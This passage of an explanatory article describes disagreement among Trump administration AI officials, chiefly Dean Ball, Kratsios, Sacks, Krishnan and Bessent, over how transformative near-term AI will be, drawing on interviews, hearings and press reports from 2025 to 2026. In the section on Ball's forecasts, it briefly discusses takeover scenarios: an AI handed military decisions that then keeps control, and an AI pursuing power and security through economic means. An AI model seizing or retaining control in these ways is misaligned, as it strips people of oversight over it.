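# Disagreement among Trump administration AI policy staff over how transformative near-term AI will be

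## The officials, their offices and the question that divided them

The second Trump administration, which took office on 20 January 2025, declared within its first week that the United States should dominate artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the officials who turned that aim into policy expected AI to remake the economy and the state within years. Others regarded it as an important technology, comparable to earlier ones, in which the country had to beat China. Most of what is publicly known about this disagreement comes from one named source, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House for about four months in 2025 and has since talked about it at length. The rest comes from speeches, official documents and press reports with unnamed sources.

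### Two officials, one slogan

Two officials could both say that America must win the AI race but expect different things from AI. One might expect AI systems to do most of today's office work within ten years. The other might expect better software, such as programs that save an accountant two hours a day and sell well abroad.

The two officials would agree on many subjects. Both want more data centres and the power stations to run them, and both want federal agencies to use AI. They disagree when a decision depends on what winning would look like. To the second official it means market share, so selling a slightly older chip to a Chinese customer can count as a gain, because it keeps the customer on American hardware. The first official is more likely to see that chip as part of what will produce the decisive AI systems, and to want it kept at home. The first will also want people inside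 government who can measure what the newest models can do, since a system that can replace an office worker may be able to replace a skilled hacker. The second may ask why the government should test a product that its customers already test. They would also differ about workers, because retraining grants are a sensible response to better software but a weak one if most clerical jobs disappear.

These are only tendencies. Someone could expect enormous change and still favour chip sales, hoping to keep China dependent on American suppliers.

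The first official holds the transformative view, the expectation that AI will reshape the economy, the state or the balance of power within about a decade. The second holds the ordinary-technology view, that AI will matter as earlier major technologies did, so policy is about adoption, market share and beating rivals. The terms people use don't reliably show which view they hold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but speakers use the term loosely. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans across cognitive fields. In Washington and Silicon Valley slang, someone persuaded that AGI is near and will change everything is "AGI-pilled". Such people had worked in the White House before Trump's return. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's adviser on AI, said in an interview with Klein (2025), *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*,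 that AGI or something like it was probably near.

Ball's own position on this scale is easy to mistake. In a conversation with Thompson (2026), in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, he described the Biden team as racing towards "some big model, after which everything is different". People in the Trump administration, "certainly myself", saw the main challenge as diffusion, by which he meant getting AI used across the economy and changing how work and organisations run. Someone who sees AI as just better software could endorse nearly all of that. Yet Ball also thinks superintelligence is very likely to arrive within twenty years. By his account, he differed from Biden's people over how the change would come, and he did not claim that it would be small. A policy document full of recommendations about adoption is therefore weak evidence of its writer's view.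 Ball was also speaking for former colleagues who may have liked the emphasis on adoption for other reasons.

### A forecast does not settle the question of regulation

Those who expect the most from AI do not always want the most regulation of it, and Ball is the clearest example. The interviewer Robert Wiblin introduced him as someone who expects some form of superintelligence, calls the use of AI in bioweapons research a real threat and worries about the power that AI companies could amass, yet is one of the field's most prominent sceptics of regulation. One of Ball's reasons is a belief about democracy that does not depend on how capable AI systems become. He told Wiblin that government is meant to be reactive, responding to impulses that come from the people.

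The opposite combination also exists. In the same interview, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ball called the AI ethics camp on the progressive left "profoundly un-AGI-pilled" and argued that its members hate the technology industry too much to believe it is about to do something meaningful. This is an opponent's ungenerous description, but the position itself is coherent. A person can think AI is overrated and still want rules against biased hiring software or fake images, because those harms don't require superintelligence.

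Two people who agree on how transformative near-term AI will be can still disagree about regulation. They may differ on whether officials can write useful rules before they understand the problem, whom the rules would empower, and whether the rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones.

The distinction matters for understanding the events of 2026, when officials fought over how far the government should test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, it was common among Trump officials in early 2025 to believe that fears about AI's capabilities were greatly overstated, but a new frontier model then had them reconsidering. An official can revise that belief and come to favour testing because a particular model is good at breaking into computers, without expecting AGI.

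### The order of January 2025 and the people behind its titles

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). He had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. In the new order, he told officials to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind them.

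He also called for an action plan within 180 days and assigned it to the assistant to the president for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They were to work with the president's economic and domestic policy assistants, the budget director and the heads of relevant agencies. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute and contains no estimate of how capable AI will become, so an official of either view could work under it comfortably.

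Michael Kratsios, who held the first of the three posts, had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at Scale AI. He became Trump's science adviser on 20 January 2025, and on 25 March the Senate confirmed him 74 to 25 as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). His principal deputy from January 2025 was Lynne Parker, a roboticist who had worked at OSTP in the first Trump term and had led the government's National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office.

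David Sacks, an investor, took the second post, which soon became known as AI and crypto "czar". Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley, with close ties to Vice President JD Vance. Sacks was a "special government employee", a status for temporary work of at most 130 days in any 365-day period. Senator Warren's office (2025) noted in a September letter about him that every day with more than trivial work counts towards the limit, and that such employees are subject to looser ethics rules because their service is supposed to be short.

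On 26 March 2026 Sacks announced that he had reached the end of that time and was leaving the post. Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that he would continue on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory body with no executive power, where he could make recommendations on technology beyond AI. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs, along with thirteen initial members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Trump had already named both men co-chairs in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Names Tech Executives to PCAST to Shape Federal Tech, Science Policy*.

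Mike Waltz left the third post in the spring of 2025, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, took it over in an acting capacity that May.

The order does not mention Sriram Krishnan's position, but he was close to the centre of policy for longer than Sacks. A former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he was senior White House policy adviser on AI from January 2025 until 30 June 2026.

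Ball ranked below all of these people. He had spent a decade at policy think tanks and had started a newsletter on AI in January 2024. Shortly after the 2024 election he published an essay on what the new administration should do, and some incoming officials contacted him. Kratsios eventually offered him a job, and Ball joined OSTP in April 2025 as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. He drafted most of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July. Officially, the plan's authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ball left in August 2025. He told Thompson that the plan was finished, that the agencies seemed keen to carry it out, and that he was most useful as an independent writer.

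He later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In 2026 he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy. By July he was its head of strategic futures, and Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior official and a key adviser were attacking his views on regulation. Because his 2025 interviews predate that job, they are safer evidence of how the White House worked than anything he has said since taking it, though even in 2025 he was describing his own achievements.

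### What OSTP could and could not do

Congress created OSTP by statute, so it is technically an agency and Congress sets its budget. Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*) that the budget is tiny and hardly grows. Many of the staff therefore formally belong to other parts of government, universities or nonprofits, and work at OSTP through various administrative arrangements. Ball's own arrangement took months to set up.

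In an exit interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that OSTP "has no formal power". It controls no money that other agencies need, policies do not have to go through it, and it cannot order a department to do anything. When he left, it had perhaps 25 or 30 people, compared with about 150 under Biden, though he had heard the Biden figure secondhand from former staff.

OSTP's powers are writing documents and bringing people together. When it "holds the pen" on a document, one of its staff keeps the draft, collects the agencies' comments and decides which to include when they conflict. If an agency is later slow to act, OSTP can first try to persuade it and then ask the White House chief of staff to step in. According to Ball, rank mattered little below the president's most senior assistants. Staff gained influence by being useful in meetings, and many people in those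 meetings had no settled way of thinking about AI. One can infer from his description that an adviser with firm expectations about AI could put many of them into official texts without anyone above him having adopted them. If so, the texts are limited evidence of what the people who signed them believed.

OSTP had usually ranked below the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) in technology policy. The NSC coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Ball called OSTP the NSC's traditional "little brother" and said that the council led most of the important policy processes under Biden. That changed in May 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 23 May that Trump and Rubio were cutting the council's staff of about 350 roughly in half and moving many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. A senior official said that the council would now "coordinate and advise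 — not carry out — policy".

Ball told Statecraft that because much of the reorganisation concerned technology, processes the council had shared went to OSTP by default, and "anything vaguely AI-related" went to him. He might, for example, inherit a draft executive order that someone else had started, and have to circulate it to every agency that would carry it out and work out what it should say. The Axios report does not mention OSTP or AI, so this account rests on Ball, who was well placed to know who received the drafts.

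He thought the cut had a drawback as well as a benefit. When the council's staff was fully engaged, the president's assistants could act together in a way that even a cabinet secretary found hard to resist. Without that staff, OSTP had more standing inside the White House but, he thought, perhaps less influence over the departments. The cut was also partly reversed. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reported later that year that Rubio had directed the council to hire again.

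### Who ran AI policy by mid-2026

A year after the cut, most of the original group had left or stepped back. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, from June 2026, described influence passing from Sacks and Krishnan to a wider set of officials, few of whom had AI as their main job. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but Amazon went to him with concerns about the safety of models from the AI company Anthropic. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff and a political strategist by trade, had not usually dealt with AI day to day. She took an interest when Bessent raised what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was holding his own technical meetings.

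Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had just imposed export controls on Anthropic. His department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government and was the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. Chris Fall represented CAISI in technical meetings in Washington that June. Inside the White House, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks and Krishnan's work, including the campaign for federal law to override state AI laws.

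Axios's list does not include Kratsios, who was still at OSTP. The new figures had come to AI through banks, cybersecurity and trade, where a model that can find weaknesses in software is a problem whether or not AGI is near. Cairncross and Bessent were by then at odds. Axios's unnamed sources said this was because Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency.

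## What officials said in public about how powerful AI would become

Before mid-2026, officials' public remarks about AI were mostly about the future, and few were specific enough to be proven wrong. By then, Bessent and Cairncross were arguing over how to respond to a model that already existed.

In their speeches, posts and testimony, Trump's officials did a lot to frame AI for their audiences but made only a handful of forecasts, hardly any of them with a date. Saying that AGI will not arrive soon is a forecast, because events can contradict it, while calling AI a tool that helps workers is framing that commits an official to very little about AI in 2030.

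### Vance, Trump and Kratsios in 2025

Vice President JD Vance spoke first, on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and said it would make people more productive but would never replace human beings. AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work could presumably replace many of them, so Vance either expected AI to stop well short of that or expected something else, such as policy, to keep people in work. He did not say which. He was also speaking to European governments, which he wanted to talk out of strict regulation, and to American workers who would hear the clip at home.

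Vance's interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 is better evidence, because Douthat pressed him. On jobs, Vance reasoned from history, saying that cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work and that there are more tellers now than when the machines arrived. He also said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years. Vance therefore knew the argument that AI would be transformative and still expected the older pattern to hold for workers. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance did not dismiss the possibility, but said he didn't know, since China might not pause as well. Both sets of remarks are from the year before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, so they are not evidence of whether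 it changed his mind.

When Trump launched the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. That is a promise to beat rivals, and it leaves open what AI will be able to do.

Kratsios talked about AI more often than either of them, usually as one technology among several. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (Kratsios, 2025), a speech he gave in Austin on 14 April 2025, described a country that had grown complacent over several decades and needed to renew itself through science and industry. He later told the newsletter and podcast Statecraft that the speech was mainly about technological stagnation, and that he thought it was a tragedy how much progress "in the world of atoms" had slowed.

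In the same interview, which Statecraft recorded on 18 October 2025, Kratsios said that AI would probably do more to open up science than anything before it. Someone could make this very large claim whether they expected AI to be a superb instrument for scientists or to do the science itself. Kratsios seemed to mean something closer to the first, as he went on to talk about scientific data held by the Energy and Commerce departments that companies could use to train specialised models.

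His interviewer then asked what he would say to the conference's hosts, who tended to be more worried than he was about AI's direction. Kratsios replied that other countries were developing AI with very different values and that the United States could not control them. He said he did not want to wake up in 20 years, when his child would be about to go to college, and wish that the country had done more to lead. He did not say whether the hosts' worry was justified. The 20-year horizon weakly suggests that he did not expect matters to be settled by 2030, though people use such phrases loosely.

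### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users had hoped for a leap but found a more modest improvement over the models the company had released in the months before.

Two days later, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted his argument in full. He said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own specialities. He thought predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself, because AI systems still could not set their own objectives and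 needed people to give them context and check their output. His evidence counts against a single runaway leader but much less against AGI, since several companies could approach AGI at a similar pace. Sacks allowed that the situation "could change" and gave no dates.

In late August, Ball said publicly that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown. Krishnan then wrote, more bluntly, that the notion of imminent AGI "has been a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable* reported. Of the officials' statements from 2025, Krishnan's comes closest to a flat forecast that AGI is not close.

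Krishnan's complaint that talk of AGI had been distracting and harmful is about its effect on policy, and it could be fair even if AGI were five years away. His claim that events had proved the idea of imminent AGI wrong is a forecast that depends on what he meant by "imminent". Many people who take AGI seriously would have agreed that it was not coming within a year, but no single product release could have settled whether it would come within ten. A disappointing model is some evidence that progress is slowing, but in August 2025 it was too early to say much about 2030.

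Krishnan was also defending a policy of selling as much of the American AI stack as possible, meaning the chips, the models and the applications built on them. Transformer also quoted him criticising Washington for thinking about technology purely in terms of control and risk, and arguing that "for the American AI stack to win, we need to maximize marketshare". That policy is easier to justify if no decisive AI system is about to appear. Krishnan may have favoured sales because he doubted that AGI was near, and he may also have found the doubt convenient. His posts fit both explanations.

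### Kratsios before the House, January 2026

Kratsios testified to a House subcommittee about the Action Plan on 14 January 2026. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) is a lightly edited transcript of the hearing. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios how he saw the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Whitesides mentioned superintelligence and said it was probably irresponsible to have no plan for it.

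Kratsios answered that the government should fund researchers who work on such problems. He said that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" could do more harm than good.

This exchange is weak evidence of how powerful Kratsios expected AI to become. He called the harm hypothetical but did not say how likely he thought it was. His answer was about regulation, and Ball could have given much the same answer even though he expects a great deal from AI.

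At the hearing, Representative Sarah McBride also asked Kratsios about standard documents recording how developers had evaluated their models. He said there was "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He predicted that most use in industry would come through smaller models that companies adapt with their own data for finance, health or agriculture, and said the government could contribute most by developing a science of measurement for all of them. This forecast fits the ordinary-technology view. Someone expecting AGI would care a great deal about frontier models, since any new and dangerous ability would probably appear in them first.

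Kratsios used the language of both views within about an hour at the hearing. When Representative Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked whether AI was ultimately replacing the purpose of work, Kratsios called it "empowering for an American worker" and expected it to free people for more demanding tasks. Earlier, he had listed rapid retraining for workers replaced by AI among the administration's programmes, and said these had to match "the speed and scale of the AI-driven transformation".

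His biggest claim that day was about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme based at the Energy Department that combines government data, supercomputers and AI to speed up research. Kratsios said its goal was to double the output of American research and development in a decade, with work that once took years taking months, weeks or even days. "If we achieve that", he said, it would be the most transformational leap in scientific innovation that the world had ever seen. An official who expected that would come close to the transformative view defined earlier. But Kratsios presented it as a goal, and he was asking Congress for money and for permission to share data across agencies, which may have given him a reason to describe the best outcome.

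A month later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) complained that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He called for hope instead and cited nuclear power as a warning of what fear can do to a technology. Sacks had made a similar argument in January, warning that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Both men were predicting how worry would affect investment and adoption, not how capable AI would become.

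### Bessent and Kratsios after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as highly adept at finding software vulnerabilities. The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) reported that Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risk. Days later, on 14 April, Bessent spoke at a Wall Street Journal event in Washington.

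Bessent called Mythos "a step function change in abilities, learning capabilities", according to The Edge Singapore. "It's all logarithmic," he said. "You go from x to the 10th power to x to the 12th", after which, he said, it becomes very difficult to catch up. He presumably meant exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The increase he described would be a factor of x squared, or a hundredfold if x is 10. He did not say what had grown by that much, and the figures were probably an illustration.

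Bessent also put the American lead over China at only three to six months. This is compatible with his other remark, because when ability multiplies quickly, a short lead in time is a large lead in ability. The country behind can stay behind indefinitely, but it still reaches each level a few months after the leader. By Bessent's estimate, a Chinese model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws would exist within six months, and banks would have about that long to repair their systems.

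Bessent's one forecast with figures was about the American share of the world's AI computing power. According to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, he said the share had risen from the 30s to the 50s in percentage terms, and he expected it to reach 70 to 80 percent within a few years. This prediction about the AI race implies that computing power is worth having in enormous quantities, which people on either side of the disagreement could accept.

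On 3 May he told Fox News that the past month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model", and that other AI companies would follow. In the same interview (Penley, 2026), he warned that Americans should be concerned about AI-driven hacks of their bank accounts.

Bessent's description of progress in April sounds much like the take-off story that Sacks had dismissed eight months earlier, in which the leader pulls away and nobody catches up. Bessent's remark in May sounds more like Sacks, who had said that the leading companies' models kept converging. Kratsios said around the same time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also shown very good cyber capabilities, which suggests that Mythos's advantage over its American competitors was short-lived. Sacks's claim about convergence therefore held up better after Mythos than his confidence that alarming predictions had failed. His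 term as czar ended in March 2026, just before Anthropic released Mythos, so his statements as czar don't show how he reacted to it.

Bessent said that the models had changed. He had become worried about what AI could do to banks, a narrower concern than how powerful AI would become. In these remarks he did not mention AGI or say that he had expected less of the models before Mythos.

Kratsios's change is easier to trace because he answered questions on the same subjects before and after it. *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (Milken Institute, 2026) is the transcript of his May 2026 interview with Julia Boorstin of CNBC. He told her that the conversation since Mythos had focused on cyber risk because that risk "is here now", but that future models might be very good at things related to biological or nuclear threats. He said the government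 therefore had to build the capacity to test models across many technical fields as they improved.

Four months earlier he had complained that evaluating a few frontier models got too much attention. Now he told an audience of investors that the government needed to be able to evaluate such models for dangers that had not yet appeared. His emphasis had clearly shifted, though he had not strictly contradicted himself. Testing a model is different from regulating hypothetical harms, and he said that the administration's proposed national framework for AI law had already called for the government to have this testing capacity.

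His broader view of AI had not changed. When Boorstin asked him whether AI would cause layoffs big enough to affect unemployment, he said he was not a labour economist, and added that the American economy had come through the Industrial Revolution and other dramatic disruptions by inventing new industries. Asked about his conversations with technology companies, he said that winning the AI race meant "adoption, adoption, adoption". He even described Mythos as an opportunity to find and patch weaknesses in government systems and build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world".

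By May 2026, Kratsios thought the next models might be dangerous in specific ways. That is consistent with his view, which he still held, that the economy would absorb AI much as it had absorbed earlier technologies.

When Krishnan announced in June that he was leaving, he gave no reason and wrote that he intended to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. His statement doesn't show whether he had revised his August 2025 forecast.

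### How much public remarks reveal

Each of these officials had a particular audience. Vance was addressing European governments, and Krishnan was defending a policy of selling American technology as widely as possible. Kratsios wanted legislators to support Genesis and foreign ministers to buy American AI. Bessent needed banks to take a software problem seriously, and he wanted his Washington audience to believe that America was ahead of China. This does not make their statements insincere, but it does make an official's tone weaker evidence than an admission that is awkward for his own position. Kratsios made such an admission when he called for testing in May, after playing down frontier evaluation all winter. Bessent made another when he said the lead over China, which he was there to boast about, was only a few months.

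Bessent's public statements can be partly checked against press reporting. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that he was privately alarmed by the slow pace of policy, which agrees with what he said on television. There is no similar check for most of his colleagues.

An official's silence about advanced AI is harder to interpret than a public statement. At the January hearing, Representative Don Beyer brought up superintelligence again and warned that what is theoretical today could be real tomorrow, but he moved on without asking Kratsios about it, so Kratsios's silence on the point tells us nothing about his beliefs. Officials also face rules about what they may discuss. Statecraft's interviewer noted constraints on the topics Kratsios could speak about, and the White House had not yet cleared the full video when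 the transcript came out. An adviser who privately expected AGI by 2030 would have had good reasons to keep quiet about it in 2025, when the administration's position was that such talk had been harmful.

Officials' titles are also a poor guide to their views. Krishnan, the senior adviser on AI, made the firmest public dismissal of imminent AGI, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the most dramatic public claim about a model's power. Kratsios, whose own remarks mostly fit the ordinary-technology view, had hired Ball, who expected superintelligence.

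Wiles, Cairncross and Baasch, all important to AI policy by mid-2026, have made no known public forecast of when AGI might arrive, and their positions are no basis for guessing what they expect.

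## What Dean Ball expected from AI, 2024 to 2026

Dean Ball has put numbers and dates on his expectations, which hardly any of his former colleagues have done. He was most explicit in his interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin says was recorded on 24 September 2025, about six weeks after Ball left the White House. Ball put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He thought general superintelligence was on course to arrive in five to ten years, or perhaps a little later.

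An official who believed Ball's estimate would expect superintelligence during the next presidency or the one after it. That official would probably plan differently from one who shared Krishnan's doubts, whatever Krishnan had meant by "imminent" when he dismissed AGI a few weeks earlier.

### Superintelligence without a sudden takeover

Ball thinks narrow superintelligence already exists. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Evo, a model that analyses DNA. He defined general superintelligence as something "robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains". He said AI had arguably already passed the average person in many of those domains, and he expected it to pass the best people in one to ten years, depending on the field.

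Ball does not accept all of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of superintelligence. He doubts the version in which the machine is almost godlike and can, for example, work out sophisticated nanomachines entirely in its own mind. He thinks intelligence alone cannot solve some kinds of problems, because solving them takes access to the physical world. His 80 to 90 percent probability is therefore for something weaker than what some of the people who most fear superintelligence mean by the word. Sceptics who take the word to mean a godlike machine may disagree with him less than it first appears.

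His doubts about an overnight AI takeover follow from the same point. He expects people to connect AI to many physical systems slowly over the next twenty years, because organisations replace expensive equipment on long cycles. Some nuclear submarines will not retire until the 2050s. The defence company Anduril sells software meant to link military hardware from different makers, and Ball guessed that even if it succeeded, linking everything would take 15 or 20 years. His time in government had strengthened this view, because the problem he saw there was getting the armed forces to use existing AI at all.

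Wiblin answered with a scenario that requires no uprising and little new hardware. A country hands most military decisions to AI because rivals' systems decide faster, and the AI then keeps control. The submarines would not need to change, because the AI would take over only the decisions about them. Ball agreed that handing over control without proper oversight would be unwise, and he doubted that a democratic leader would have any incentive to do it. He admitted that autocracies were harder to predict. His answer is weaker than his argument about equipment because it relies on leaders' good sense under pressure.

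Ball also thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that a model will turn on humanity by itself, mainly because of its incentives. He said that war is expensive and destroys value, and that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are companies. In his experience, more intelligent people and societies tend to look for deals that benefit both sides, so an AI that wanted power and security would probably try to create enormous economic value.

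The argument that trade is better than force assumes that the other side has something worth buying, but Ball himself worries that most people may soon have little to sell. He also does not expect anyone to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, though he thinks society will muddle through. He said that a rich world with aligned AI would be hard to tell apart from a rich world with unaligned AI. If that is right, years of good economic results would be poor evidence that the systems were safe.

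### Growth that leaves most people out

Ball told Wiblin that gross domestic product (GDP) would be much higher in 2040 than today, but he did not find this very reassuring. He argued that for most of the history of capitalism, growth has gone together with human wellbeing because capital and labour were in balance. He said this balance depended on the technology of the time and that AI could upset it.

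In the dark future Ball described, AI does nearly all the cognitive work that now occupies people in a city like Washington. A few politicians and company owners remain at the top. Some other people live well off protected positions, such as lawyers if the law still requires a human in court. Everyone else does things such as home care, religious practice or sex work for one another in something like a gift economy. New kinds of office work don't help them, because AI does those better too.

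Ball's view differs from Vance's argument about bank tellers at that last step. Vance's example works because tellers moved on to tasks that cash machines could not do. Ball was describing a machine that may leave people no such tasks, at least in office work.

Ball compared AI to the agricultural revolution. By available measures such as nutrition, bone density and height, hunter-gatherers seem to have been healthier than early farmers. Landowners gained enormously, while the people who worked the land came under their control. Ball said that he was no expert and that scholars dispute this account, but the evidence had largely persuaded him. The comparison supports the claim that a society can become more productive while most of its members are worse off for a very long time, but it doesn't show that AI will have this effect.

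He was also concerned about the companies, and said that if OpenAI were worth $50 trillion, that would be "a really big problem for us". He saw openly released models, which anyone can download and run, as a possible counterweight, and said this was part of what first drew him into AI policy. In public he had tended to defend open models on the grounds that they help innovation and diffusion. He believed those arguments too, but chose them because they suited the audience of the time. His writing is therefore incomplete evidence of his beliefs, as he has sometimes left out the most dramatic part of his reasoning because his readers were not ready for it.

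### Agents first, discoveries later

His newsletter, Hyperdimensional, shows how he came to these expectations. Its welcome post in January 2024 listed questions about law and institutions, such as how the law should treat personal data and how regulators should approve drugs once researchers can develop them faster. One can ask all of these without believing AGI is coming. Some months later he published an overview of his positions, and the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he was a board member, quoted his remark that AI was at its core "a philosophical endeavor".

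In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. Ball told 80,000 Hours that after using it a little, he thought that at least superhuman mathematical reasoning was well within sight. A year later he thought he had been slightly too optimistic about the method, but he still believed stronger versions of the existing reasoning models could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

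Shortly before he joined OSTP, Ball (2025) explained why the method mattered in *Where We Are Headed*, an essay of 27 March 2025. He told readers to forget chatbots and think about agents, meaning language models that can plan and carry out intellectual work using software. A developer starts with a model that sometimes succeeds at a task, such as arithmetic or a legal brief, and uses reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts until success becomes common. This works best when the answer is easy to check. A computer can mark a maths problem, while a legal brief is harder to mark, but another model can grade it fairly well, and the graders improve as the models do. Ball suggested that readers consider, during a working day, how easily someone could verify each thing they did. He suspected that this could often be done "very cheaply".

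Ball also expected costs to fall. He asked readers to imagine a bright junior employee who works for $10,000 a month this year, $1,000 next year and $100 the year after.

Ball expected scientific discovery to come later, because checking a new theory usually means running an experiment. Experiments take money and laboratory space, the results often contradict the theory, and even a confirmed invention still has to go into mass production. He therefore expected cancer cures and room-temperature superconductors around the mid to late 2030s, though perhaps sooner. The big exception was research that needs only computers, above all AI research, which he thought could start to become automated by the end of 2025. He also thought the AI race would go to the country that could both invent new technologies and manufacture them at scale, and that America was not remotely on track to do so.

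Ball strongly doubted that AI would fully automate jobs within a few years, because even a 99 percent reliable agent needs people to handle its failures, just as the robotaxi company Waymo keeps remote staff to help cars that get stuck. He worried more about young people. He thought that once managers saw where automation was heading, they might hire juniors only if the law required a human, the job involved physical presence, or the candidate was extraordinary. He saw millions of disappointed graduates as a political danger in a country that probably already produced too many aspiring elites.

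Shortly before he joined the Trump White House, Ball wrote that the near-term change would basically come from business software and that adoption would take time, but also that most of the thinking and doing in America would "soon be done by machines, not people". He expected the change to extend beyond companies. If the head of an organisation staffed by agents gave an order, the agents would carry it out exactly, without layers of managers misunderstanding or resisting it. He pointed out that Trump's allies were promoting the theory of a "unitary executive", in which the president has complete control of the executive branch, and that such control might be more achievable by the end of Trump's term than anyone had imagined.

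Ball used milder language when he left government on 11 August. In *Know Thyself*, published in Hyperdimensional, he called AI a "macroinvention" and said the Action Plan rested on a belief that American institutions could adapt to it. The steam engine was also a macroinvention, so Vance could have used the same word.

Five weeks later Ball described the split in Washington more directly in his essay in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025). He wrote that some people think systems able to do all human cognitive work are coming soon, while others think this impossible or won't take the idea seriously. Both groups are optimistic about AI, but one believes in AGI and the other in "really good LLMs" (large language models). This is close to the division between the transformative view and the ordinary-technology view. Ball's own position on regulation drew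 on both, since he thought existing law and institutions could, with effort, cope with the current models.

### Why he wanted to wait

Ball expected far more than today's models, however, and Wiblin asked him how he could fear so much and still oppose most regulation.

At first, Ball was unsure how AI would develop. For example, he did not know how developers might achieve continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. They might let a model read an enormous amount of text at once, which would change little about how to govern it. Or they might build a model that rewrites its own internal settings as it works, so the model a government tested in March would be different by June. Ball did not want to write rules that assumed either outcome. He was equally unsure whether AI companies would end up like utilities selling a standard product or like Standard Oil, the American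 oil monopoly.

He also argued that rules are hard to reverse. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that an early choice narrows later ones. A law based on current fears could damage open models, and the country might then discover that it needed them to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful. He allowed that open models might instead turn out to be terrible, but either way he wanted to know before anyone wrote the answer into law.

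The same risk applies to a new regulator. Suppose a state sets up an office to prevent AI-assisted pandemics. When AI begins to threaten the jobs of teachers, actors and therapists, their unions and associations will use every power the government has, and an office already overseeing AI companies would be an obvious one. Ball cited laws in Nevada and Illinois that bar chatbots from providing mental health services as an early case of a profession protecting itself. He expected AGI to change government, so he saw little point in stretching ageing institutions to cover it. He feared that hasty rules would lock the country into a bad arrangement and bring about the future they were meant to prevent.

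He also wanted more confidence before making policy than before making his own decisions. If he were 60 or 70 percent sure of his picture of the future, he would bet on it in financial markets, but he would not impose it on millions of people. Wiblin objected that people often want a doctor to use even suspicions she can't yet prove. Ball replied that he distrusted his own intuitions and thought others should distrust theirs more than they do.

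### The exceptions, and two California bills

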